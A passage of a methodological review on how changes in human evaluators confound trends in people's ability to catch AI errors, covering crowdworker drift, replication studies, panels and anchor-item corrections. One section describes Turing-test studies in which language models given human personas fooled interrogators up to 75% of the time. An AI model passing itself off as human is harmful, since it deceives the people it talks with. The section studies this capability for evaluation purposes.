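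Frequent chatbot users in this sample had more literacy (a correlation of 0.41) but also more trust (0.33). Yazan and colleagues left frequency of use out of their model because it overlapped with these measures, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. For someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use, the extra literacy would multiply the odds of overcoming a wrong answer by about 1.18, and the extra trust would multiply them by 0.88. The net effect is a factor of about 1.05, or almost nothing. Participants rated their trust after the task, so the chatbot's mistakes may have affected those ratings.

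*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found something similar by comparing people directly. Over-reliance on an AI assistant's wrong advice ranged only from 26.9% to 29.9% across groups that used AI more or less often. It was also almost the same for people who regularly used AI to check facts as for people who had only tried it.

Subject knowledge doesn't guarantee good use of AI advice either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and their own skill did not predict how well they used that help. One strong team rejected too much correct advice, while one weak team accepted too much wrong advice. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students reported noticing false statements mostly in coding and technical topics. The study attributes this to their knowledge of the field, though they may also have asked more questions about it.

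### Why the results conflict

People probably learn to recognize AI prose in a different way than they learn to find its errors. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that a machine wrote it, so each use gives them another example of machine prose. Errors in the draft aren't marked, so the user learns from them only by noticing them. Years of use could therefore teach a person how chatbots write without teaching them much about the mistakes chatbots make.

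Even for AI text, the advantage depends on the material. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 language model researchers and practitioners on text in nine languages. They averaged 87.6% accuracy, but only about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. The study had no inexperienced group for comparison. In most of the tests, they saw a human text and an AI text side by side and picked the human one, which is easier than judging a single text. Under the usual assumptions, a d' of 1.63 gives 88% correct on such pairs and 79% on single items. Familiarity with chatbots has had no consistent effect in Turing tests, where people try to identify a machine by talking to it.

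Researchers also mean different things by experience. Russell's experts used language models to write or edit, while Kamali's team asked about use of generative AI in general. Jost's team counted people as having security experience if they had taken a security course or worked for a security company. Karpinska and colleagues compared occupations instead, and found in 2021 that English teachers could tell model-written stories from human ones, while Mechanical Turk workers could not.

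A narrow range of experience makes any effect of experience harder to find. Most of the programmers who judged assertions had between one and ten years of experience, at least moderate skill in Python and some experience with language models, so there were few beginners to compare with the experts. If experience and accuracy have a correlation of 0.5 among all programmers, the expected correlation in a sample with half the usual spread of experience is about 0.28. With 86 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size could easily miss it. Each programmer judged at most ten assertions, which made individual scores noisy and would have weakened the correlation further.

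Russell's study had the opposite problem, because its two groups came from the ends of the range. Screening removed the frequent users with middling scores, which widened the gap between the groups. Few studies give the same test to people across the whole range. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) notes that most evidence on how experience affects the checking of AI code comes from separate studies of students and professionals.

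### A gap between people and a change in people

Even a large, unselected comparison of experienced and inexperienced people would not show that people improve with experience, because it could not separate what they had learned from differences that were already there. The readers who did well in Russell's study may have been unusually attentive to prose before they used a chatbot. People who are good at recognizing machine writing may also be more likely to take work editing it.

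This matters when correcting a trend for growing familiarity. In the invented case, 20% of participants are frequent AI users who catch 85% of flaws and the rest are novices who catch 50%, so the observed rate is 57%. Half of the novices might then become frequent users while the model stays the same. If use produces the skill, those people rise to 85% and the observed rate goes up to 71%. If the original frequent users were better judges to begin with, nobody's detection rate changes and the observed rate stays at 57%.

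In the second case, the result of Kitagawa's method is misleading. Frequent users now make up 60% of the sample, but most of them still catch only 50% of flaws, so their group average drops from 85% to about 62%. The method gives a composition effect of +9 points and a within-group effect of -9 points. An analyst would conclude that flaws had become harder to find and that a more experienced pool had offset this, although neither the model nor anyone's ability had changed.

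People can learn to detect AI content when someone teaches them. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 points after their half-hour lesson, about twice the gap between rare and frequent users beforehand. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that people who received feedback on their answers did better than those who did not. Everyday chatbot use rarely provides such instruction, so these results don't show how much an ordinary user would improve over several years.

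## What happened when the same study was run again

A few teams have repeated a study with new participants, keeping the items and instructions the same or nearly so. The results often changed, sometimes by as much as a reader might expect from a new model. A gap between experienced and inexperienced people in a single study can't show how large such changes will be. Participants in these repeats checked facts, rated generated text, talked to chatbots or wrote software. None of the teams tracked people's ability to find errors across several generations of AI models.

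### Four months of fact-checking

In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge 60 statements about COVID-19 from early 2020. The fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated the statements on a six-level scale from "pants on fire" to "true", and the researchers took ten from each level. Each worker judged six of these statements, one from each level, and two test statements, one clearly true and one clearly false. For each judgment, workers had to write a justification of at least 15 words and choose a web page as evidence, using a custom search engine that excluded PolitiFact. To finish, they had to rate the clearly false statement below the clearly true one and spend at least 10 seconds on each judgment.

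The first 100 workers completed the task in May 2020. The researchers repeated it in June, July and August with the same statements and checks, each time with 100 workers who had not been in an earlier batch. In each batch, ten workers judged each statement.

| | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per statement | 222 seconds | 168 seconds | 182 seconds | 140 seconds |
| People who started but failed the quality checks | 46 of 334 (14%) | 40 of 269 (15%) | 116 of 436 (27%) | 54 of 278 (19%) |
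| Meaningless answers on 24 often misjudged statements | 27 of 186 (15%) | 42 of 208 (20%) | 102 of 199 (51%) | 166 of 220 (75%) |

Workers' average ratings were clearly closer to PolitiFact's in May and June than in July and August. In July, and more obviously in August, the typical rating no longer rose steadily from the falsest statements to the truest. The average ratings of individual statements in May and June correlated at 0.87, while August's averages correlated less strongly with those of every other month.

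Roitero and colleagues called an answer meaningless if the chosen web page had nothing to do with the statement (one was a site for making flashcards) and the justification explained nothing. By August, these answers accounted for almost all the errors on the statements the researchers inspected. They report that removing them barely changed the average ratings. However, they compared the result with the ratings from May, when such answers were rare, so this doesn't show how much better the August results would have been without them.

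Every batch judged the same 60 statements. If each had instead judged answers from a newer chatbot, the same scores would have suggested that chatbots' mistakes were getting harder to catch. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so participants can't have used it to write the meaningless answers.

The evidence that workers could find changed between batches. When two workers searched for the exact words of a statement, their top ten results shared an average of 64% of their websites if the workers were in the same batch and 42% if they were in different batches. Later workers may have had worse pages to choose from, or news coverage may have shifted to other topics.

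The researchers also invited people from earlier batches to repeat the task, and the results make this explanation less convincing. Returning workers used the same search engine in the same months as new workers, yet their average error stayed about the same. Their errors were similar to or smaller than those of new workers, apart from a few small exceptions involving the August batch. They also took longer, spending 213 seconds on each statement in August compared with 140 for new workers. Poorer search results could explain the decline only if they somehow misled new workers much more than returning ones.

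Excluding earlier workers is a more likely cause. By August the rule shut out 300 people who had completed the task. Difallah's team estimated that the platform had more than 100,000 workers, so plenty remained, but the researchers may have run short of people willing to do this task carefully. The task paid $1.50, which the researchers set with the American minimum wage in mind. At May's pace, eight statements took about half an hour, so workers earned roughly $3 an hour. August's workers were faster and earned nearly $5. The recorded times may include breaks, but fixed pay per task rewards speed, and the careful workers willing to accept less per hour may have mostly taken part in the first two batches.

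Roitero's team did not test this explanation. A fifth batch open to everyone would have helped, because a recovery in quality would have pointed to the exclusion rule, while continued poor quality would have pointed to a wider change on the platform. With only four batches, quality may also have dropped because of an unlucky draw of workers in July and August.

The returning workers' good results don't show whether people learn from doing the task, because those who returned may have been more careful than the others from the start. Only 29 people returned in June, 42 in July and 71 in August, or between a fifth and a third of those who had completed earlier batches. Someone who had found the task tedious in May had little reason to do it again for another $1.50. Roitero's team compared the returning workers with other workers, not with their own first attempts, and concluded that they had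 learned from experience. Most of them judged different statements the second time, so they were not just remembering answers.

A check of the participants' backgrounds would not have revealed the decline. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023; final version 2025), a doctoral thesis, concludes that the four batches were largely alike in background and therefore comparable. The analysis tested how well age, education, political views and other questionnaire answers predicted errors, and whether this changed from batch to batch. This is an indirect test, because two batches could have a different mix of people even if background affected errors in the same way in both. But background had at most a small effect on errors, so even a large change in the mix could not have caused much of the decline. The amount of effort people made did change, but the questionnaire did not measure it.

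The phrase "improvement over time" in the thesis's abstract applies only to the returning workers. A reader who compared studies by their abstracts would not learn that newly recruited workers' scores had fallen.

### The same stories on different days

Results can also vary over a much shorter period. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked workers to rate short stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt and likability. Reddit users wrote 200 of the stories, and GPT-2 wrote others from the same prompts. Three workers rated each story, and each was paid 20 cents per story. Workers had to be in an English-speaking country, have an approval rate above 90% and have completed at least 1,000 tasks.

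The researchers ran the task with the human stories on three different days, using new workers each time and always starting on a weekday between 11:00 and 11:30 a.m. Pacific time. The table shows the average ratings from these and other runs.

| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | Human | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, day 2 | Human | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
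| Workers, day 3 | Human | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers shown both kinds together | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers shown both kinds together | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| English teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| English teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

How GPT-2's stories compared with the human stories depended on the day the human stories were rated. For relevance, GPT-2 scored 0.27 points below the human authors on day 1 but only 0.02 below on day 3. For likability, it scored slightly above them on day 1 and 0.31 below on day 2. A team that rated the human stories only once could have concluded either that GPT-2 was clearly worse or that it was about as good.

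Many workers were not reading the stories. Mechanical Turk's records overstated their working time because workers would accept several tasks at once and leave them open. The records showed one worker averaging 360 seconds per story, but Karpinska and colleagues calculated 22 seconds from the gaps between submissions. When they removed everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds, they lost about 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual runs. The share of inattentive workers evidently varied a great deal between runs with very similar entry rules. On day 2, removing these workers raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33.

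The number of ratings also overstates how many people were behind each average. Most workers rated one or two stories, while a few prolific ones could supply over half the ratings in a run. Three workers for each of 200 stories makes 600 ratings, but the average could still depend mostly on a few people, and replacing them would be enough to change the average.

Three English teachers gave much clearer results. They rated the human stories first and GPT-2's stories a week later, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They scored GPT-2's stories 0.65 points lower for coherence and 1.28 lower for relevance, but found the grammar just as good. Three other teachers, hired through Upwork, also rated GPT-2's stories significantly lower on coherence, relevance and likability. The teachers had rated 200 stories before they saw GPT-2's, so practice might have made them stricter. But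 crowdworkers also gave GPT-2's stories lower ratings when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, which suggests that most of the difference came from the stories themselves.

A researcher who had crowdworkers rate one model and teachers rate the next could easily get the trend wrong. Suppose a later model wrote somewhat better stories than GPT-2 and the teachers rated their relevance 3.0. Compared with the crowdworkers' 3.44 for GPT-2, this would look like a decline.

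Readers rated the stories' quality and didn't have to say which ones came from a machine. In one respect, this is closer to flaw detection than a test of AI text recognition would be, since a low coherence rating means the reader noticed that something didn't fit. However, the researchers had no list of actual flaws to check the ratings against.

### Repeats by other laboratories

Karpinska's team repeated its own study, whereas laboratories in the ReproHum project repeat human evaluations of generated text published by others. Usually two laboratories repeat each evaluation, and they agree on how to handle any unclear instructions in the original. Differences in design are therefore less likely to explain a disagreement between the two laboratories than a disagreement between either laboratory and the original study.

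Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report several such pairs. For one study of paraphrases, both laboratories confirmed the original order of all four systems. For a study of meeting summaries, the original evaluators had given the reference summaries an average of 4.70 out of 5 for informativeness, but one laboratory's evaluators gave them 4.60 and the other's gave them 2.40. The original study had only four evaluators, so one unusually strict person could have had a large effect.

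The laboratories also got different results when they repeated a study of explanations for fact-checking verdicts. Evaluators ranked three explanations of each claim by how well they covered it. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) found much the same pattern as the original study, with the reference explanation ranked best on average. The other laboratory's evaluators ranked the reference explanation worst. Either report alone would have given readers the wrong idea of how repeatable the study was. The original scores are also in some doubt, because neither laboratory could recalculate them from the raw data.

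One evaluation in the project directly tests error detection in AI text. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeat of a 2022 study in which two evaluators checked machine-written definitions of scientific terms. The evaluators could use the internet, and they marked whether each definition contained an error. The table shows the share of definitions they marked as wrong.

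| System | Both evaluators, original | Both evaluators, repeat | At least one, original | At least one, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

The original evaluators found large differences between the systems, while the new ones found almost none. The average of the two columns for each round gives the share of definitions that a typical evaluator flagged. Across the three systems, this share rose from 49% to 66%, so the new evaluators were quicker to report an error. If the original differences between the systems were real, the new evaluators were also worse at telling good definitions from bad ones. But the study had no independent record of which definitions were wrong, so it's equally possible that they caught errors the original pair had missed. The missing record also makes it impossible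 to calculate a false-alarm rate or d' for either pair.

Repeats of human evaluations very rarely match the original results as closely as one repeat of an automatic evaluation did. In *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024), software scored the output of several text generators in an original run and in a repeat. The two sets of scores had correlations above 0.99 and always ranked the systems in the same order, though the scores did not match exactly even with identical code.

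When two laboratories disagree, Belz and colleagues now ask language models to do the evaluation as well. If the models agree strongly with one another, with the original study and with one laboratory, the researchers infer that the other laboratory's evaluators were probably unusual, though not necessarily careless. This assumes that the models aren't all making the same mistake, which is doubtful because their errors often coincide.

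### One Turing test with two groups of people

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran nearly the same experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and then with 158 people on Prolific, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two pools. An "interrogator" messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Participants took turns as interrogator and as the human "witness", so the AI's human competitors came from the same pool as its judges.

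The systems included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. In some games, the researchers gave a language model a persona, telling it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
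| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 6.3 points |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 19.3 points |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 20.7 points |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 14.4 points |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 8.7 points |

All six systems fooled people on Prolific more often than they fooled students. For LLaMa with the persona, the difference between the pools was 19 points, about as large as the difference between LLaMa and GPT-4.5. If we treat the games as independent, the 95% interval for those 19 points is about 7 to 32, so chance is an unlikely explanation. ELIZA played only 133 games, so its 9-point difference could be due to chance.

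If one team had tested LLaMa with its persona, and another had tested GPT-4.5 a year later and compared the results, the apparent gain would depend on whom each team recruited.

| LLaMa tested on | GPT-4.5 tested on | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Students | 23.8 points |
| Prolific | Prolific | 10.8 points |
| Students | Prolific | 30.1 points |
| Prolific | Students | 4.5 points |

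If the study had switched from students to Prolific participants between runs, AI would seem to have become far more convincing, whereas the opposite switch would make it seem to have barely improved. The gains within each pool also differ, but their intervals are wide, at about 11 to 37 points for students and 0 to 21 for Prolific, so they could reflect the same underlying improvement.

The choice of pool affected which systems passed. When LLaMa and GPT-4.5 had no persona, students could tell both models from a human, but people on Prolific could not by the usual standard, because neither model did significantly worse than chance there.

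The students' better performance is harder to explain. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on what they shared with the human witnesses, such as knowledge of campus lunch spots and current slang. If so, the score depends on how much background the interrogator and witness share as well as on the interrogator's skill at spotting AI. The students might have lost their advantage if their human partners had been recruited from Prolific.

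The AI systems' instructions also differed slightly. The student version included the psychology department's current courses and placed the AI in San Diego, while the Prolific version included the study's pay and placed the AI in one of many American cities. Students received course credit, and Prolific participants received $13.75. Jones and Bergen did not vary these details separately, so the gap can't be attributed to the interrogators alone.

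Participants' answers to an exit survey did not explain the gap either. Age, knowledge of language models, how often people used chatbots and the other characteristics surveyed had no consistent effect on accuracy across the two pools. On Prolific, accuracy varied with gender, the number of games played and how intelligent people thought AI was, but none of these mattered among the students. Adjusting for chatbot use with Kitagawa's method would probably have left most of the gap.

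The students' ages varied so little (mean 20.9 years, standard deviation 1.6) that an effect of age could hardly have appeared among them, which weakens the result for age. Prolific participants averaged 39.1 years, and their ages ranged much more widely. Age could still account for part of the difference between the pools, although accuracy did not vary significantly with age within the Prolific group.

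Jones and Bergen had earlier run simpler tests in which each interrogator talked to one partner and decided whether it was a human or a machine. They recruited visitors to a public website for a test they first reported in 2023, and people on Prolific for one in 2024. In both tests, interrogators judged ELIZA to be human in 22% of games. In the 2024 test, they judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games and real people to be human in 67%.

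The 54% isn't directly comparable to GPT-4.5's overall 73% from 2025 because the test formats differed. With a single partner, the result depends partly on how readily interrogators judge a partner to be human. That tendency matters much less when they have to choose between two partners, and a system indistinguishable from a person would then score 50%. The formats aren't equivalent, even though ELIZA scored similarly in both.

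The 2025 study excluded 12 of its 138 student recruits and 11 of its 169 Prolific recruits because they reported having taken part in a similar experiment. A team that doesn't ask about prior participation may recruit a more practiced group each year.

All these results concern how human a system seems in conversation, not whether people notice its errors. In the 2025 study, one of the better clues to whether a partner was human was that the partner didn't know something. The size of the gap between the participant pools is a reason to be cautious about studies of flaw detection, but it can't be used to correct their results.

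### Developers who would not work without AI

In the studies discussed so far, the researchers largely decided who could take part. METR, an organization that studies what AI systems can do, found that participants' own choices can also undermine a repeated study. METR (2026) describes two trials of whether AI tools speed up experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

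In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39% longer). The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. In that trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning programmers (interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for 47 new programmers (interval 15% less to 9% more).

The change could be real even though the intervals overlap. In a rough calculation that treats the trials as independent, the shift from the first trial's result is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, for both returning and new programmers. The bigger problem is who took part in the second trial and which tasks they submitted.

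When the study was run again, more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those.

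These choices make AI look less useful than it is. For example, if AI cut the time for half of all tasks by 40% and made no difference to the rest, the average saving would be 20%. If programmers withheld half of the tasks that AI speeds up, those tasks would make up only a third of the trial, and the average saving would drop to about 13%. As the tools get better, people withhold more tasks, so the measured improvement falls further below the real one. METR therefore thinks the second trial's estimates are probably a lower bound. It describes its data as very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

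METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes most of the refusals came from higher expectations of AI, but that lower pay contributed. Because both changed between the trials, the data can't show how much each mattered. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to record how long a single task took.

Bringing back some of the original programmers did not solve these problems. The 19% slowdown is an average for everyone in the first trial, while the 18% saving comes only from the ten people who agreed to return. A fair comparison would need the first trial's result for those ten alone. They had also accepted a third of their former pay and agreed to work without AI half the time, so they may have differed from those who declined. The new programmers worked on a wider range of projects, including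 smaller and less mature ones, so the gap between the 18% and 4% savings may be weak evidence about the effect of experience with the trial.

The trials measured productivity, so they provide no evidence about whether programmers were getting better or worse at finding AI errors. A programmer who accepts AI code without reading it may finish sooner but miss more bugs. Some participants also told METR that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI.

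A detection study that forbids AI help could lose participants in the same way. People who use a chatbot for most of their work may decline to review code without one, or give up partway through. Unlike in METR's trials, the direction of the bias would be hard to predict. The remaining participants will score too low if the people who leave are good at recognizing AI's mistakes, and too high if those people trust AI too much. To find out which had happened, researchers would need to record who refused and who dropped out, and ideally offer some of them higher pay to complete the same items.

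## Designs that separate a change in the models from a change in the people

Researchers can keep turnover from distorting a trend by testing the same people in every round. They can also show the same items in every round to whoever takes part, compare old and new models on the same day, or adjust the results afterwards. No single design removes every kind of drift.

### Fixed panels

A fixed panel lets researchers compare each person's scores with that person's earlier scores. Lasting differences between people, such as how carefully they read, affect every round equally and so cancel out in the comparison.

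Retesting the same people doesn't remove the effect of their experience with AI, because that experience grows between tests. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. One warned that the same people would be more familiar with language models after only six months and would perform differently as a result.

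Panels also lose people. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) report in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* that an American election panel lost 36% of its respondents in less than a year. The GESIS Panel, a German survey that features in *A Longitudinal Framework for Predicting Nonresponse in Panel Surveys* (2019), has done better, with about 90% of invited members taking part in each wave from 2015 onwards. Its organizers still recruit new members every two years. A panel of crowdworkers would probably shrink faster. If half of them leave the platform within 404 days, as Difallah's team estimated for Mechanical Turk, 53% will still be there to invite a year later.

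Attrition does the most harm when the people who leave differ from those who stay. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) notes that less engaged and less motivated members drop out earlier. In a detection panel, this would make the average member more careful each year, which alone might raise the score.

Losing even a few participants can affect a study's results. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports on four annual waves of interviews about AI in museums. The group shrank only from 23 people in 2023 to 19 in 2026, but it lost both of its collection researchers, one of whom had strongly resisted AI. Their departure may partly explain why resistance seemed to fade. The repeated interviews may also have made the remaining participants pay more attention to AI.

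Soprano surveyed crowdworkers about what keeps them out of longer studies, and recommends careful scheduling, partial payments, bonuses and layouts that work on any device. Platforms could help by letting researchers send reminders. Workers also fear having their performance measured, which is the purpose of a detection panel. People who suspect they did badly may be the least willing to return. Soprano also recommends giving workers feedback, but in a detection panel this shouldn't include the correct answers.

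### How much people learn from the test

People learn much more from a detection task when they see the correct answers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 254 Czech speakers each judged 17 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair by GPT-4o and the other by a person. Those who saw the correct answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. With feedback, each further trial multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.05, which would raise a person's accuracy from 55% to 74% over 16 trials. Without feedback, accuracy showed no significant trend.

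Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, analyzed 7,943 judgments by 214 people, who were right about 59% of the time. They found a learning effect of 0.1–0.2%, which they called practically negligible. But if that gain applied to each text, it would add 4 to 7 percentage points over the 37 texts the average participant judged, enough to matter in a panel if it lasted until the next round.

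In Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy on news items rose over the first 15 to 20 judgments. After about 30 it fell, and participants increasingly called items fake. The later decline is weak evidence, because fewer than a quarter of participants judged more than 22 items, and those who did may have differed from the rest from the start. The published totals also imply about two judgments per person, which conflicts with the stated minimum of five. About 98% of the items were machine-made, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

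These studies tested whether people could recognize AI text or fake news, and people may learn to find bugs or wrong calculations at a different rate. Still, researchers can limit practice effects in a panel by withholding the answers, keeping sessions short and starting every session with a few unscored items. The panel also needs far more than five members, or one unusual reader can change the trend, as happened in Russell's group.

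### Adding new people to a panel

A refreshment sample is a group of new people who take the test at the same time as a later round of the panel. Deng and colleagues explain how it can correct for attrition. Suppose each person passes or fails in each of two rounds and stays or leaves in between, which makes eight combinations. The panel shows how common each of the four combinations is among the people who stayed. It also shows what share of people left and how they did in the first round. The refreshment sample adds the second-round pass rate for the whole population.

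That makes seven equations for eight unknowns. Analysts get the eighth equation by assuming that first-round and second-round results each affect the chance of staying, but don't interact. In 500 simulations with 10,000 panel members and 5,000 new people, this method recovered the true values almost exactly. Under the more common assumption, that leaving depends only on what researchers have already recorded, the estimate of one key value was 0.54 instead of 0.3, and its 95% intervals almost never contained the true value.

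The method also assumes that taking part doesn't change later answers. Survey researchers call such a change panel conditioning and have a good deal of evidence that it happens. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, examines what researchers can learn when some people leave a panel and taking part changes those who stay. If 80% of the panel stays, scores follow a normal curve, and researchers make no assumptions about who left, they can narrow the average effect on those who stayed only to a range 0.70 standard deviations wide. For yes-or-no answers, Okubo cites an earlier result that the range for the whole population is as wide as the attrition rate. If a panel lost 36% of its members, researchers could narrow the effect of practice only to a range 36 percentage points wide.

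Researchers need a further assumption to narrow the range. One option is to use the returning members' first-round scores. Suppose returning members catch 68% of flaws in round 2 and new recruits catch 60%, but the returning members had already scored 4 points above their group's average in round 1. Subtracting those 4 points from the 8-point gap leaves 4 points as the estimated effect of taking part. This assumes that their lead would otherwise have stayed the same. Roitero's team could have used first-round scores in this way to check whether their returning workers had been more careful from the beginning.

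On a crowdsourcing platform, the new recruits also come from a pool that may have changed since the panel began, so the remaining 4 points could reflect a difference between the two years' recruits. Researchers can avoid this problem by inviting a random half of the first-round participants to the second round and all of them to the third. A third-round difference between the two halves would measure the effect of the extra session, if similar people dropped out of both.

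New recruits should join in every round. Okubo shows that with a longer fixed interval between recruitments, researchers can't tell whether the effect of repeated participation is leveling off. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) finds even more ambiguity when new people join only every fourth wave. Even with yearly recruitment, researchers can't separate a steady practice effect from a steady yearly trend, so the age-period-cohort problem remains.

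### Anchor items

Anchor items can reveal drift even if every participant is new. Researchers choose a set of flawed and sound items before the first round, keep it private, and mix it with new items in every round. If a change in the people affects both sets equally, then

change on new items = effect of the models + effect of the people

change on anchors = effect of the people

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves the effect of the models. The same subtraction works for false-alarm rates if both sets contain sound items.

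The Turing tests by Jones and Bergen allow a trial of this correction. Switching from students to Prolific between LLaMa and GPT-4.5 gave an apparent gain of 30.1 points, and the opposite switch gave 4.5. ELIZA can serve as the anchor. Its result was 18.3% with students and 27.4% on Prolific, a change of 9.1 points. The corrected gains are

30.1 − 9.1 = 21.0 points

4.5 + 9.1 = 13.6 points

Both lie between the two single-pool gains, 10.8 points on Prolific and 23.8 points with students. The correction therefore removes most of the disagreement that switching pools created.

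This success depended partly on the choice of anchor. The table shows the corrected gains with each of the four systems that could have been the anchor.

| Anchor | Change from students to Prolific | LLaMa with students, GPT-4.5 on Prolific | LLaMa on Prolific, GPT-4.5 with students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.1 | 4.5 |
| ELIZA | 9.1 | 21.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 8.7 | 21.4 | 13.2 |
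| GPT-4.5 without persona | 14.4 | 15.7 | 18.9 |
| LLaMa without persona | 20.7 | 9.4 | 25.2 |

Using LLaMa as the anchor overcorrects. The correction requires the change of pool to affect all systems equally, but with the persona it raised GPT-4.5's result by 6.3 points and LLaMa's by 19.3. ELIZA works well as an anchor here because its change lies between those two.

ELIZA's change is also imprecise. It rests on 60 games with students and 73 on Prolific, which gives a standard error of about 7 points if the games are independent. The 95% interval is then about 3 to 39 for the corrected gain of 21.0 and about −5 to 32 for the gain of 13.6. Reducing the standard error of the anchor's change to 2 points would take about 870 games in each pool. Correcting a comparison with a small set of anchor results can easily add more error than the bias it removes.

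The scale also matters, because a score near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Log odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, have no upper or lower limit. On that scale the two corrected gains are 0.79 and 0.72, much closer together than 21.0 and 13.6, though with so few games the closer agreement could be luck. Changing the scale doesn't help if everyone catches the anchor flaws. If participants already find 95% of them, an improvement that would add 8 points elsewhere can add at most 5, and the rest will look like a change in the models. Anchors work best if people catch roughly 40% to 80% of them in the first round.

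Anchors can go out of date in other ways. If their answers leak onto the internet, participants or their chatbots may do well only on the anchors. The correction then subtracts too much, and the new model's flaws look harder to find than they are. A similar error can occur when newspapers publicize an older model's verbal habits, because readers learn to spot the old text without getting better at spotting the new. Conversely, people who use current chatbots every day may improve only on current prose. Their anchor scores then stay the same, and their improvement looks like a weakness of the new model.

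Anchors can also go out of date, because an answer that was correct in 2024 may be wrong in 2027, and the web pages that participants use to check it may disappear. Researchers can reduce all of these risks by taking anchors from several models and topics and avoiding questions whose answers change. The main drawbacks are the work of verifying the anchors and the time participants spend on them instead of on new items.

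### Old and new models on the same day

In a concurrent comparison, researchers save a model's output when it is current. In a later round, they randomly assign that round's participants to judge either the saved output or output from the newest model. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in experience, habits and access to chatbots, apart from chance differences, so researchers don't have to measure those characteristics.

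Suppose participants in 2026 caught 57% of model A's flaws. In 2028, new participants catch 70% of the same flaws and 62% of model B's. The observed change from 57% to 62% then splits exactly:

+5 = (62 − 70) + (70 − 57) = −8 + 13

The people available in 2028 catch 8 points fewer of model B's flaws than of model A's, and 13 points more of model A's flaws than their predecessors did. Anchor correction gives the same −8 if model A's flaws are the anchors, because the 57% cancels out. The researchers could get the −8 without a 2026 study, but they could not then recover the earlier 57% from any measurement in 2028. They also can't assume that the gap would have been 8 points for the earlier participants, since the gap between LLaMa and GPT-4.5 was more than twice as large with students as on Prolific.

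Medical researchers have a similar problem in platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and add treatments along the way. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021) distinguishes concurrent controls, who entered the control group while a given treatment was in the trial, from non-concurrent controls, who entered before that treatment joined. Including non-concurrent controls makes the estimate of the treatment's effect more precise, but can bias it if patients or their care have changed. In a detection study, the people who judged model A in 2026 are non-concurrent controls for model B.

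One way to use the earlier patients more safely is to give each period of the trial its own baseline in the statistical model. This works if time affects every treatment equally, and anchor correction requires a similar assumption. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) describes another method, which gives earlier controls less influence the more they differ from current ones. A detection team could use either method to combine several years of results for one set of saved output.

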